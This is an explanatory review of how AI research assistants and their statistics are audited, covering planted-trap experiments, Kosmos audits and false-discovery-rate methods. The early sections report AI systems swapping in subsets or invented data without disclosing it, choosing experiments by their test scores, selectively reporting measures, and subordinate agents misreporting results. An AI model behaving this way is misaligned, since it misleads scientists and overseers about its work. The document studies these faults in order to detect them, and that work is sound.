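A laboratory test produces evidence independently of the AI system. But some assistants also analyse data, so the same system proposes the hypothesis, picks the data and the measure, runs the code and decides which result to report. The choices that bias a count of laboratory successes can all happen inside one program within hours, and the reader usually sees only the finished report. Robin's analysis agent, for example, found a much larger effect for ripasudil than a human scientist did in the same experiment. Auditors can investigate how such systems reach their results by planting traps in an invented task, or by repeating an analysis on real data and comparing the result with what chance would produce.

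### An invented task with planted traps

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah; final version in PNAS, October 2026) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. Both take a machine-learning problem, run experiments and write a paper with little or no human help.

The researchers invented a problem so that it could not have appeared in either system's training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether its label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might accept a row only if it contains exactly three triangles, its fourth shape is red, the number of squares is even, and the first triangle comes before the first circle. The systems had to devise a method that learns the rule from labelled examples, then measure the method's accuracy on a separate test set.

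In one experiment, each system had to choose four of 20 datasets for its tests. The datasets ranged from easy to very hard, but had random names and appeared in a new random order each time. The 2025 preprint of *The More You Automate, the Less You See* reports that Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four datasets on the list. Choosing four at random would produce that set about once in 4,800 runs. AI Scientist v2 instead favoured easy datasets when it could see how well existing methods scored on them.

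Taking the first four datasets does no harm when the order is random, but lists in real prompts seldom are. If a scientist happens to list the easiest datasets first, Agent Laboratory will probably test on those, and readers of the paper won't be able to tell why.

A second experiment tested whether systems improperly use the test data. The researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. The predictions of a method that has learned the rule perfectly will differ from every reversed label, so with 20% reversed it can't legitimately score above 80% on the full test set. A higher score means that the method had access to the test labels or that the system changed the data.

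The researchers ran each system 20 times and found no peeking. Five runs of AI Scientist v2 scored above the ceiling, three of them at 100%, because the system had used only part of the data or generated its own. Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling once, scoring 71% against a limit of 70%, after testing on a subset. In another run it made up a dataset, giving faster prototyping as the reason in its log. Neither paper from these two Agent Laboratory runs disclosed the change, and some of AI Scientist v2's papers also omitted it.

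Testing on data that the system wrote itself is a more serious change than testing on a subset. On a subset of 1,000 examples, a perfect method would reach 71% by luck about a quarter of the time. But a score of 100% on data the system wrote is no evidence about the data the researchers supplied, and reporting it as such is like analysing simulated patients and reporting them as real ones.

The ceiling can't reveal every leak either. If peeking raised a method's accuracy from 55% to 75%, the score would still look legitimate. Several of Agent Laboratory's methods scored close to 50%, which is no better than guessing, so a leak could have raised their scores substantially without pushing them past the ceiling.

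A third experiment offered a choice between two equally valid measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes:

shape-weighted accuracy = Σ (c_i × r_i) / Σ c_i

Here c_i is the number of different shapes in row i, and r_i is 1 if the method labels the row correctly and 0 if not. The other measure counts colours instead of shapes. The researchers then reversed 30% of the labels either among rows with all four shapes, which lowers the shape measure more, or among rows with all four colours, which lowers the colour measure more. A system that selects evidence to make its results look better would report only the higher figure.

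Agent Laboratory's choice of measures mostly followed their order in the prompt. When the shape measure came first, the system reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which shape gave the less flattering result. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. AI Scientist v2 reported both in more than half of its runs, but in 16 of 40 it replaced them with other measures, such as training loss. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but the test offered little incentive for it, because the two measures differed by only three to five percentage points with a simple baseline method.

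### Swapping the test scores

The most serious fault, found in the fourth experiment, is in how the systems choose among their own experiments. Standard practice in machine learning is to fit a method on training data, choose between methods on validation data, and use the test data once, at the end. If a system instead tries many methods and keeps the one with the highest test score, the score it reports will be partly due to luck, another instance of the winner's curse.

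Luo and colleagues took 20 research projects and picked five candidate experiments from each. The five ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They then made a second version of each set, reversing only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results now had the worst test score. A system that selects properly would ignore the test scores and make the same choices in both versions. Each system chose 200 times from the original sets and 200 times from the reversed ones.

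| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, swapped | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Only the test scores had changed, so they must have caused the shift. In both systems, the language model that evaluates experiments receives the test results as part of its input. Withholding them should remove the bias, although the study did not test this.

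The swapped candidates are artificial, and a careful scientist would suspect a mistake if a method did badly on training data and very well on test data. The 49% is therefore a sign of how much test scores count in AI Scientist v2's choice, not an estimate of how often it reports a bad experiment. With ordinary candidates, the usual result would be an inflated accuracy figure, which is much harder to notice. An assistant that analyses patient data could inflate its results in the same way by dividing the patients in twenty ways and reporting the division with the largest difference in survival.

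AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, a model from early 2025. Newer models may follow instructions about data and measures more faithfully, but they would not necessarily fix the selection step, because the system's design would still supply that step with the test scores.

### Auditing with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues next tested whether a reviewer could find such faults. They gave a language model a set of rules for detecting five problems: poor choice of benchmarks, leaks of test data, misuse of measures, selection on test results, and undisclosed changes to the dataset. Half of the projects contained the problem being checked for. When the model had only the finished paper, it was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flaws found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.42. These figures suggest that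 the model missed roughly two-thirds of the flawed projects. When it also had the logs and the code, it was right 81.5% of the time and its F1 score was 0.81.

This is strong evidence that these faults can go unnoticed in a finished paper, but weaker evidence that a log audit would catch them in practice, because the auditing model's prompts specified what to look for and the researchers had planted some of the faults. For the preprint, they created leaks by changing the code so that the training data included the test set, then edited the logs to match. Those logs were certain to contain a trace of the fault, but a real system's logs may not. Luo and colleagues describe their method as a set of rule-guided prompts, not a general-purpose auditor.

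The 81.5% also depends on half of the projects being flawed. If only one project in ten were flawed, and the model's error rate were the same for flawed and sound projects, only about a third of its alarms would be correct. A log audit of this quality works well for choosing which studies a person should examine, but is too unreliable for rejecting studies automatically.

### What the developers of Kosmos measured

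Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, takes a real dataset and an objective from a scientist. It alternates between analysing the data and searching the literature for up to 12 hours, then writes its reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Every statement in a report links to the code or paper behind it, which gives an auditor much more evidence to check than an ordinary article does.

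The developers took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to check each one without seeing Kosmos's code or citations. They reported the results as percentages, and the counts in the table are inferred from those.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Count that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature review | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
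| All statements | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The interpretations matter most because a hypothesis is an interpretation. With only 19 in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy is about 34% to 80%. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and their evaluators found that it often makes claims that are too strong. Each discovery in a report contains about 25 claims, so at the overall error rate about five would be wrong.

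Some of the people who rated Kosmos's statements may have had a stake in the result. The developers call the evaluators independent, but the paper's contributions list credits ten co-authors, one of them at Edison Scientific, with evaluating Kosmos's output.

A data-analysis statement counted as accurate if the scientist's own analysis reproduced it. This check catches coding errors and invented numbers, but it does not rule out chance, because two people can correctly calculate the same coincidental correlation from the same dataset.

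For some discoveries, the developers also looked for the pattern in other data. One report claimed that, as mice age, a vulnerable group of nerve cells loses activity in a family of genes that maintain the cell membrane, while immune cells in the brain become more likely to engulf those nerve cells. The developers had their own data-analysis agent test this claim. All five runs on the original data supported it, but because they used the same agent and dataset, they are closer to one check than to five. Another five runs on data from a different research group also supported the claim, though the changes were smaller. This is better evidence, because a chance pattern in the first dataset would be unlikely to recur in the second.

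### A null-model test, step by step

A null model is a simulation of the results that chance alone would give. In *When AI Does Science*, Humza Nusrat and Omar Nusrat used null models to audit three hypotheses that Kosmos had generated from radiation biology data. One hypothesis was that the activity of DNA damage response genes before irradiation predicts how strongly a cell later responds through p53, a protein that controls the cell's reaction to DNA damage. The dataset had complete measurements for four human cell lines.

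1. Give each cell line two scores. The first is the average activity, before irradiation, of the five damage response genes that Kosmos had named. The second is the average rise in nine genes controlled by p53, six hours after irradiation.
2. Rank the lines on both scores and calculate Spearman's correlation, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a line's two ranks and n is the number of lines. With four lines, this is 1 − Σd²/10. The squared differences added up to 14, which gives ρ = −0.40.
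3. Define chance. Draw five genes at random from the same dataset, calculate the first score from them instead, and correlate it with the unchanged p53 scores.
4. Repeat the draw 10,000 times.
5. Count how often the random genes give a correlation at least as far from zero as the observed one, in either direction. They did so in 75.6% of the draws, so the p-value is 0.756.

Kosmos's five genes therefore did no better than most random sets. A reader can check the figure by hand, because four lines can fall in only 24 orders. Two of these give a correlation of ±1, six give ±0.8, two give ±0.6, eight give ±0.4, and the other six give values closer to zero. So 18 of the 24 orders, or 75%, give a correlation at least as extreme as the observed one.

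The audit has a weakness. By the same count, even a perfect correlation across four cell lines would arise by chance in 2 of the 24 possible orders, or about 8% of the time, so even a true hypothesis was almost certain to miss the auditors' 5% threshold. They call this hypothesis refuted, but it would be fairer to call it unsupported.

### Verdicts on the other claims

The second hypothesis was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, before irradiation predicts how strongly breast cancer cells respond to it. The third was that a score based on a 12-gene signature predicts how soon prostate cancer will return after radiotherapy and hormone treatment.

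| Claim | Data | Observed result | Random genes that did as well | Auditors' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage response genes predict p53 response | 4 cell lines | ρ = −0.40 | 75.6% | Refuted |
| OGT predicts the repressed response | 16 cell lines | r = 0.23 | 34.1% | Not supported |
| CDO1 predicts the induced response | 16 cell lines | r = 0.70 | 0.39% | Supported |
| 12-gene signature predicts recurrence | 248 patients | Concordance index 0.613 | 1.7% | Uncertain |
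| Same signature, by size of effect | 248 patients | Hazard ratio 2.46 | 37.4% | Uncertain |

The signature shows why the choice of null model matters. A conventional test of whether the score is related to recurrence at all gave a p-value of 0.007, which is strong evidence that it is. The null model tests whether these 12 genes are better than 12 chosen at random, and more than a third of random 12-gene signatures had a hazard ratio at least as far from 1. The auditors cite earlier work in which most random signatures were significantly associated with breast cancer outcome, and they suspect that many gene sets track how fast the tumour cells are dividing.

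However, the hazard ratio is a questionable basis for that comparison because it gives the change in risk for each one-unit rise in the score. A signature whose scores barely vary between patients can therefore have a large ratio and still predict poorly. The audit describes no rescaling to correct for this. The concordance index avoids the problem because it depends only on how the scores rank the patients. It is roughly the chance that, of two patients, the one with the higher score relapses first, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On this measure, the Kosmos signature beat about 98% of random ones, so the case for it may be slightly stronger than the verdict suggests.

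The evidence for CDO1 may be weaker than the verdict suggests. The null model compares it with one randomly chosen gene at a time, as if Kosmos had picked CDO1 before looking at the data. If Kosmos instead found the gene by scanning the dataset for strong correlations, one would expect it to rank in the top 0.4% even if it had no effect. In a dataset of 20,000 genes, 78 would rank at least as high. A stricter null model would repeatedly shuffle the response scores among the cell lines, rerun the whole search, and compare CDO1 with the best gene from each run.

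The auditors acknowledge that they reused the datasets Kosmos had analysed, so their tests can expose a weak claim, but confirming a strong one would take new cell lines or new patients. Four claims are also far too few to estimate an accuracy rate. The mixed verdicts don't contradict the developers' figures, because the developers mostly checked whether single statements were correct, and the statement "the correlation is −0.40" would have passed that check.

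### Honest analysis that fails to answer the question

An analysis can be reproducible and free of manipulation and still be poor research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central research questions of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was meant for. The agent had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. One author from each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

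Both reviewers rejected what they read. The paper on personas received 2 out of 6 and the other received 1. Both reviewers were impressed that the agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a better story. Subordinate agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each error before the final draft. The agents also dropped their more attractive claims when early tests failed. The two systems in the PNAS study did worse, but the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison.

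The agents failed through poor judgement. On the second question, the agent tried six approaches in small experiments, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called the step from a few failed signals to that conclusion "a huge leap". On the first question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget. Automated reviews had raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

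Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent program and saw similar failings, so the first set-up is probably not the only cause. The evidence is still thin, since it covers only two papers, and newer models may do better. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and had their own answers to the same questions. Some members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near.

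In medicine, this kind of failure would lead to false negatives. An assistant might test a drug on too few samples to detect a real benefit, accurately report that it found none, and then wrongly conclude that the drug does not work. An auditor looking only for manipulation would approve the analysis, and the laboratory might drop a useful treatment.

### Which records an auditor needs

The faults in these studies leave traces in different places, so no single file is enough.

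| Record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| The hypothesis and analysis plan, saved before the system sees the outcomes | Whether the claim changed to fit the results |
| The data as supplied and as used in each analysis | Whether the system dropped, altered or invented data |
| All code that ran, with its settings and random seeds | Coding errors, and leaks between training and test data |
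| The results of every experiment, including abandoned ones | How many attempts preceded the reported result |
| Everything the model that chose among experiments received | Whether it could see the test scores |
| All prompts and human interventions | Which choices came from people |

Software logs can easily omit human interventions. Kirgis and colleagues recorded that they had repaired a fault in the agent program, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. For one of the Kosmos discoveries, about Alzheimer's disease, the developers ran 35 cycles but preferred the findings from cycle 8. They wrote new titles and summaries for those findings by hand, and Kosmos produced the final report from them. If the developers had not disclosed this, readers would credit Kosmos with a choice that people had made.

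Full records can't always be public because they may contain patient data or passwords. For example, one of the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues saved an access token in its project files. A journal or regulator could instead let an auditor inspect the records in confidence.

### What full logs leave out

A complete log covers only one run. Mitchener and colleagues report that separate runs of Kosmos may not reach the same discoveries, which gives users a reason to run it several times. If someone runs it ten times and submits only the most striking report with its full log, the auditor will find nothing wrong. The provider's usage records could reveal the other nine runs, as could a rule requiring researchers to register each run before it starts.

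Some biases also can't be detected from a single log. Luo and colleagues found Agent Laboratory's preference for the top of a list only by running the system a thousand times with the order shuffled, and they had to alter the test scores to expose the fault in its selection. An auditor therefore needs to be able to run the same version of the system as well as read its records. A model's written reasons are no substitute, since they may not be what determined its choice.

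People make other decisions before the log begins, such as how to prepare the data. In preliminary runs for three of the seven Kosmos discoveries, the results varied with this preparation. A log also does not show better experiments that the system never considered. Kirgis and colleagues had full logs of both projects and still disagreed about whether the agents had lacked creativity, reasoned badly or become stuck on their first ideas.

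A log also adds no new observations, so even a complete record of the CDO1 analysis can't show whether the gene would predict the response of a seventeenth cell line.

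## Statistical limits on false discoveries among many hypotheses

Even an honest analysis with a complete log can produce false discoveries by chance, and more tests produce more of them. Suppose an AI research assistant tests 1,000 false hypotheses and accepts every one whose p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect, so each false hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing. The assistant will therefore accept about 50 false hypotheses.

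When few of the tested hypotheses are true, a large share of the accepted ones can be false, as with any other check. If 50 of the 1,000 are true and the tests detect 80% of them, the tests will accept about 40 true hypotheses and 48 false ones. The 5% significance level limits how often a false hypothesis passes, but someone deciding what to follow up needs to know what share of the accepted hypotheses are false.

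The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, a hypothesis then needs a p-value below 0.00005. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery at or below 5%, but it also rejects many true hypotheses. A laboratory looking for leads can usually tolerate some false ones if it knows roughly how many to expect. The false discovery rate (FDR) expresses this as the expected share of false claims among all claims accepted:

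FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

Here R is the number of accepted hypotheses, V is the number of those that are false, and E is the average over many repetitions. The "max" sets the share to zero when no hypothesis is accepted.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The standard way to keep the FDR below a chosen level q is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
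2. Give the p-value at rank k the limit q × k/m.
3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit.
4. Accept that hypothesis and all those ranked above it in the list.

The table applies the procedure to ten p-values with q = 5%.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
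| 5 | 0.042 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.048 | 0.030 | No |
| 7–10 | 0.12 to 0.83 | 0.035 to 0.050 | No |

The fourth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure accepts the first four hypotheses, including the third, whose p-value was above its own limit. Six hypotheses would have passed without correction, and only one with Bonferroni.

When four of ten hypotheses pass a p-value cut-off of 0.02, the estimated false share among those four is at most 5%, because ten false hypotheses would produce 0.2 passes on average, and 0.2/4 is 5%. If every hypothesis is false, accepting any of them makes the false share 100%, so keeping the false discovery rate (the expected false share) at or below 5% means accepting nothing at least 95% of the time. An AI assistant that tested 1,000 false hypotheses would therefore usually report no discoveries, instead of the 50 expected on average from testing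 each one at a cut-off of 0.05.

The guarantee applies to the average over many lists, so any one list can contain a larger share of false discoveries. Within a list, a hypothesis with a p-value of 0.019 is more doubtful than one with a p-value of 0.001. The standard guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to have a certain kind of positive dependence.

### Successive tests and e-values

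The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure starts from a complete list of p-values, but an assistant often runs one test of a hypothesis, looks at the result, and decides whether to run another. If it stops at the first p-value below 0.05, a false hypothesis has a 14% chance of passing within three independent tests.

E-values let researchers decide when to stop testing based on the results so far. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expectation is at most 1 if the hypothesis of no effect is true. It is like the payout from a $1 bet against "no effect" at fair odds. If there is no effect, the gambler can't expect to make money, even by staking all the winnings on the next test and choosing when to stop. The final sum is the product of the e-values, and its expectation is also at most 1. The chance that it reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would push the expectation above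 1. Researchers can therefore reject "no effect" at the 5% level if the product is 20 or more.

One formula for turning a p-value into an e-value is e = 0.5/√p. P-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09 give e-values of 5, 2.5 and 1.67. Their product is about 20.8, just above the 20 needed to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. A p-value above 0.25 gives an e-value below 1 and so reduces the product.

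With this flexibility, the same data provide weaker evidence. A single test needs a p-value of 0.000625 to reach 20 with this formula. Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, would turn the same three into one of about 0.002, far below 0.05. But it assumes that the tests are independent and that their number is fixed in advance.

### POPPER's tests and results

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that tests hypotheses in this way. One language-model agent derives a testable implication from the hypothesis and designs an analysis. A second model checks whether the test is relevant. Another agent writes and runs the code and returns a p-value, which the system converts to an e-value. Testing stops when the product of the e-values reaches the cut-off or the budget runs out. The researchers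 worked at the 10% level, so their cut-off was 10, not 20.

In one example, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. The first test looked for physical interactions between proteins and gave a p-value of 1, which halved the running product from 1 to 0.5. The second found that the gene's activity correlated with that of related genes across tissues (p = 0.0088), raising the product to 2.67. The third test failed to run. The fourth linked rare variants of the gene to immune traits (p = 0.00047), for a final product of 30.78. The three p-values alone would give about 61, so POPPER seems to have cautiously counted the failed test as another p-value of 1.

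POPPER is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute hypotheses. But the system tries to refute the claim that there is no effect, so in practice it looks for support for the proposed hypothesis. Under the prompt for its final summary, the model must also conclude "False" whenever the evidence falls short, so high-stakes users should read that verdict as "not shown".

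Huang and colleagues measured POPPER's error rate, the share of false hypotheses it accepted, and its power, the share of true hypotheses it accepted. One set of true hypotheses came from DiscoveryBench, a collection based on published research in six fields. The other two sets concerned genes that regulate the immune proteins interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma, with a large gene-editing screen as the approximate answer key. The researchers created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data. Each cell in the table gives the error rate, then the power.

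| Method | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3%, 63.8% | 8.2%, 58.0% | 8.5%, 59.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4%, 61.0% | 34.0%, 89.7% | 30.0%, 71.7% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method | 31.1%, 74.1% | 26.4%, 80.0% | 17.3%, 65.0% |
| General coding agent (ReAct) | 7.8%, 38.3% | 0%, 1.0% | 0%, 2.0% |

POPPER's error rates are close to the 10% target, and it found far more true hypotheses than the general coding agent. Its error rate on DiscoveryBench is slightly above the target, but the researchers counted a method as successful if the target fell within one standard deviation of its result. Fisher's method performed poorly, which suggests that its assumptions matter in practice.

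Nine computational biologists and POPPER were compared on 18 interleukin-2 tasks, with each biologist taking two. The hypothesis was true in half of the tasks. POPPER's error rate and power did not differ significantly from the biologists', and it finished 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. The speed advantage is clear, but the study is too small to establish equal accuracy. Even no errors on nine false hypotheses would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 28%. Two of the nine biologists also described themselves as beginners at analysing genetic data.

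The share of accepted hypotheses that are true can also be well below 92% when the error rate is 8%. If 5% of the hypotheses tested are true, the interleukin-2 figures imply that only about 27% of the accepted ones would be true. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the error rate does not make the discoveries true.

### Controlling the whole list

Huang and colleagues suggest correcting for this with e-BH, a version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values, but they did not test it. For K hypotheses and a target level α, e-BH accepts the k hypotheses with the largest e-values if each e-value is at least K/(αk). Among ten hypotheses at the 10% level, a single discovery would need an e-value of 100, while four would need 25 each. ZAP70's e-value of 30.78 would not be enough by itself, but it would be if, for example, three other hypotheses had e-values of at least 25. Unlike the original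 procedure, e-BH works however the tests depend on one another, which suits an assistant that tests many related ideas on overlapping data.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested e-BH on discoveries made by language models. Without statistical control, between 40% and 95% of the discoveries were false, depending on the method. Adding e-BH brought this close to the 10% target but lost 36% of the true discoveries on average, probably in part because the design reserves half of the queries for testing hypotheses on fresh data. These rates may not carry over to biology, because the hypotheses concerned the behaviour of other AI models, such as how often a model writes summaries of more than 100 words.

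E-BH also requires a team to set a maximum number of hypotheses before testing starts. If the team allows for 1,000 and tests only 100, every hypothesis needs ten times as much evidence as it would with a maximum of 100. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested. But it requires that the part of the system that chooses the next hypothesis receive only broad bands of evidence, not exact results, and stop testing a hypothesis once it reaches a preset limit. In their experiments, DISCO made more true discoveries than e-BH at the same FDR target.

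*Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) covers the case where a scientist or a language-model agent tests some hypotheses, learns from the results and proposes more. These "online" procedures control the false discovery rate (FDR) as the list of hypotheses grows. E-values are often easier to construct than p-values when earlier results determine which data to collect next.

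### Conformal selection

Conformal selection uses a model's scores and the results of earlier tests to help a laboratory choose which untested candidates to pursue, whereas the methods above need a test of each hypothesis. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, developed it for problems such as drug screening. It works with any scoring model, even a poor one, as long as the model was not trained on the previously tested candidates.

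For each new candidate, the laboratory counts the past candidates that failed despite a higher score. With n past candidates, successes included, and no tied scores, the candidate's "conformal p-value" is:

p = (1 + past failures that scored higher) / (n + 1)

Each new candidate's value estimates the chance that a candidate would both score that high and fail. The laboratory then runs the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on these values to set a cut-off score.

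Suppose a laboratory has 999 past results and 500 new candidates, and wants an FDR of at most 10%. Twenty new candidates and three past failures have scores of 0.8 or more. The lowest-scoring of the twenty candidates then has a p-value of at most 4/1,000, or 0.004. Its limit at rank 20 is 0.1 × 20/500, also 0.004, so the laboratory can select all twenty. Based on the past results, about 500 × 0.004 = 2 of the twenty, or 10%, would be expected to fail.

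Jin and Candès tested the method on 41,127 compounds screened against HIV, of which about 3% were active. They used a fifth of the data as past results and another fifth, about 8,000 compounds, as new candidates. The table gives averages over 100 random splits.

| Target FDR | Measured FDR | Compounds selected | Share of active compounds found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6% | 26.5 | 7.9% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 64.2 | 17.4% |
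| 50% | 49.5% | 240 | 41.0% |

The FDR stayed just below each target, but at the 10% target the method missed more than 90% of the active compounds. The researchers used a small neural network, and a better model would probably find more. The guarantee limits false leads but not missed treatments. Jin and Candès acknowledge that this can be a drawback in healthcare, where both kinds of error matter and some errors do more harm than others.

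In one test, about 80% of the compounds that a standard method predicted to be active with 90% confidence were inactive. The 90% was correct as an average over all compounds, but inactive compounds were so common that errors on a small share of them outnumbered the real hits.

Conformal selection works only if past and new candidates are exchangeable, meaning that only chance determines which candidates are in which group. The random splits of the HIV data ensured this. Jin and Candès warn that in practice, past screening may have favoured certain compounds, and a new disease target may behave differently. In the example above, if failures among the new candidates were four times as likely to score above 0.8 as past failures, the laboratory should expect eight failures among its twenty selections, or 40%. This could easily happen if an upgraded assistant wrote proposals that were more convincing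 but no more likely to be true.

The records of current AI research assistants are also too short. Most published counts of their tested proposals are below 15, and experts usually chose which proposals to test. With 15 past results, the smallest value the formula can give is 1/16, or 0.0625. To select any of 30 new proposals at a 10% FDR, the laboratory would have to select at least 19 of them. Conformal selection is therefore more practical for large compound screens. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites one such application, TxConformal, which controls false discoveries when AI predictions are used to select therapeutic candidates.

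### If the system sees the data first

An e-value has an expectation of at most 1 only if the choice of test does not depend on the data the test will use. Suppose an assistant looks at 20 genes with no effect and tests only the one with the strongest pattern. If the e-value is calculated as 0.5/√p, it will average about 4. After three such rounds on separate data, the product of the e-values will average more than 60, so a product of 20 or more will no longer be good evidence of an effect.

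POPPER's design agent sees only the names and descriptions of the tables and columns, which prevents this kind of search. But the agent that runs the analysis inspects the data and then picks a statistical test to suit them, while the proof requires the test to be chosen before the agent sees the data. The measured error rates suggest that this did little harm in the experiments, but the theorem does not cover tests chosen this way.

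The proof also assumes that the language model's training was independent of the data. That is doubtful for POPPER's public genetic databases, because the model was probably trained on papers that report findings from them. It could propose a test whose result appeared in its training data, and POPPER would then count old evidence as new. The error measurements would probably not reveal this, because the researchers made them on shuffled data, which no longer contained the published patterns.

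### If the test does not bear on the hypothesis

Multiplying the e-values also requires every test to follow from the main hypothesis. If the gene has no effect on interleukin-2, the effect each test looks for must also be absent. In one of POPPER's false positives, the plan was to test whether variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The agent instead tested whether the variants affect the activity of RAB39A itself in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. The p-value was tiny, but the result had no bearing on interleukin-2.

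Errors jump without the relevance check, which shows that it catches many such tests. But the check is also a language model, and it rated about 85% of proposed tests as strongly relevant, compared with 77% for human raters.

POPPER's error rate on false hypotheses is probably higher in real data than the 8–10% in the table, which comes from shuffled data. Shuffling removes the correlations that can arise when two genes are active in the same immune cells although neither regulates the other. In real data, such a correlation across tissues, like the one in the ZAP70 example, would give a low p-value for a false hypothesis. More tests of this kind would not help, because they would repeat the same error and multiply the false evidence.

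The p-value itself can also be wrong. *Fisher-R1* (2026) reports that current language-model agents may make subtle errors even on well-defined hypothesis tests. In an analysis of 128 failed POPPER runs, the most common fault was misreading a p-value or its context, which happened in 36% of the runs. Neither Benjamini-Hochberg nor e-values can correct an invalid p-value.

### If discarded attempts go uncounted

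In the Benjamini-Hochberg example, suppose the assistant had run 40 tests and deleted 30 with p-values above 0.05. With m = 40, the first four limits fall to 0.00125, 0.0025, 0.00375 and 0.005. Only the hypothesis with p = 0.001 remains a discovery, because the other three passed only when the list was incomplete. Rerunning POPPER causes the same problem. If each run has a 10% chance of accepting a false hypothesis and the runs are independent, ten runs have a 65% chance of accepting it at least once.

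Kamitani and Shirakawa express this as a likelihood ratio. In their illustration, a false claim has a 2% chance of producing a convincing result in one attempt, compared with 90% for a true claim, so the ratio is 45. If someone makes 20 independent attempts and reports the best, a false claim produces a convincing result 33% of the time and the ratio falls to about 3. As a remedy, they propose running the entire process, including the choice of what to report, on data that contain no effect. This negative control measures how much selection weakens the evidence, even if nobody can count the attempts, provided it repeats the same selection.

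In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that AI agents make it easy to produce analyses that favour a claim, while analyses that could have refuted it are never run or never reported. They propose that agents should mainly search for ways a claim can fail. Corrections for multiple tests cannot replace this search because they only use the results they are given.

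### When the assistant changes

An error rate measured for one version of an assistant may not hold for the next. When Huang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER's error rate on the interleukin-2 hypotheses rose from 8.2% to 78%. The e-value formula stayed the same, but the weaker model evidently failed to supply relevant tests and valid p-values. Both models are old, but replacing any model could have a similar effect.

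Sun and colleagues show that even one extra test can raise the error rate. In studies of whether two versions of a drug deliver the same dose to the body, two tests each had an error rate near 5%, but an assistant that tried the second whenever the first failed had a rate of 5.87%.

The proposed solution, "continual validation", tests each new version of the assistant on freshly simulated data with no true effect. A version goes into use only if the upper confidence limit on its error rate is below 4.52%. The confidence requirement becomes stricter with each update, so the chance of approving any version with an error rate above 4.52% stays below 0.5% over any number of updates. Fresh simulations matter because an assistant tuned on a fixed set of test cases could pass all of them and still fail on new data.

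In trials with Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposing the updates, error rates without validation reached 9.8% in the drug studies and 18.3% in tests of new product features. With validation, they stayed at or below 4.5%, and the assistants kept 82% and 96% of the power of the best valid updates. This is good evidence that validation works for routine analyses where a simulation can reproduce how the data might vary. The guarantee covers only the simulated scenarios, and it is much harder to simulate every way a new hypothesis about a disease could be false.

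## Validation requirements for different uses

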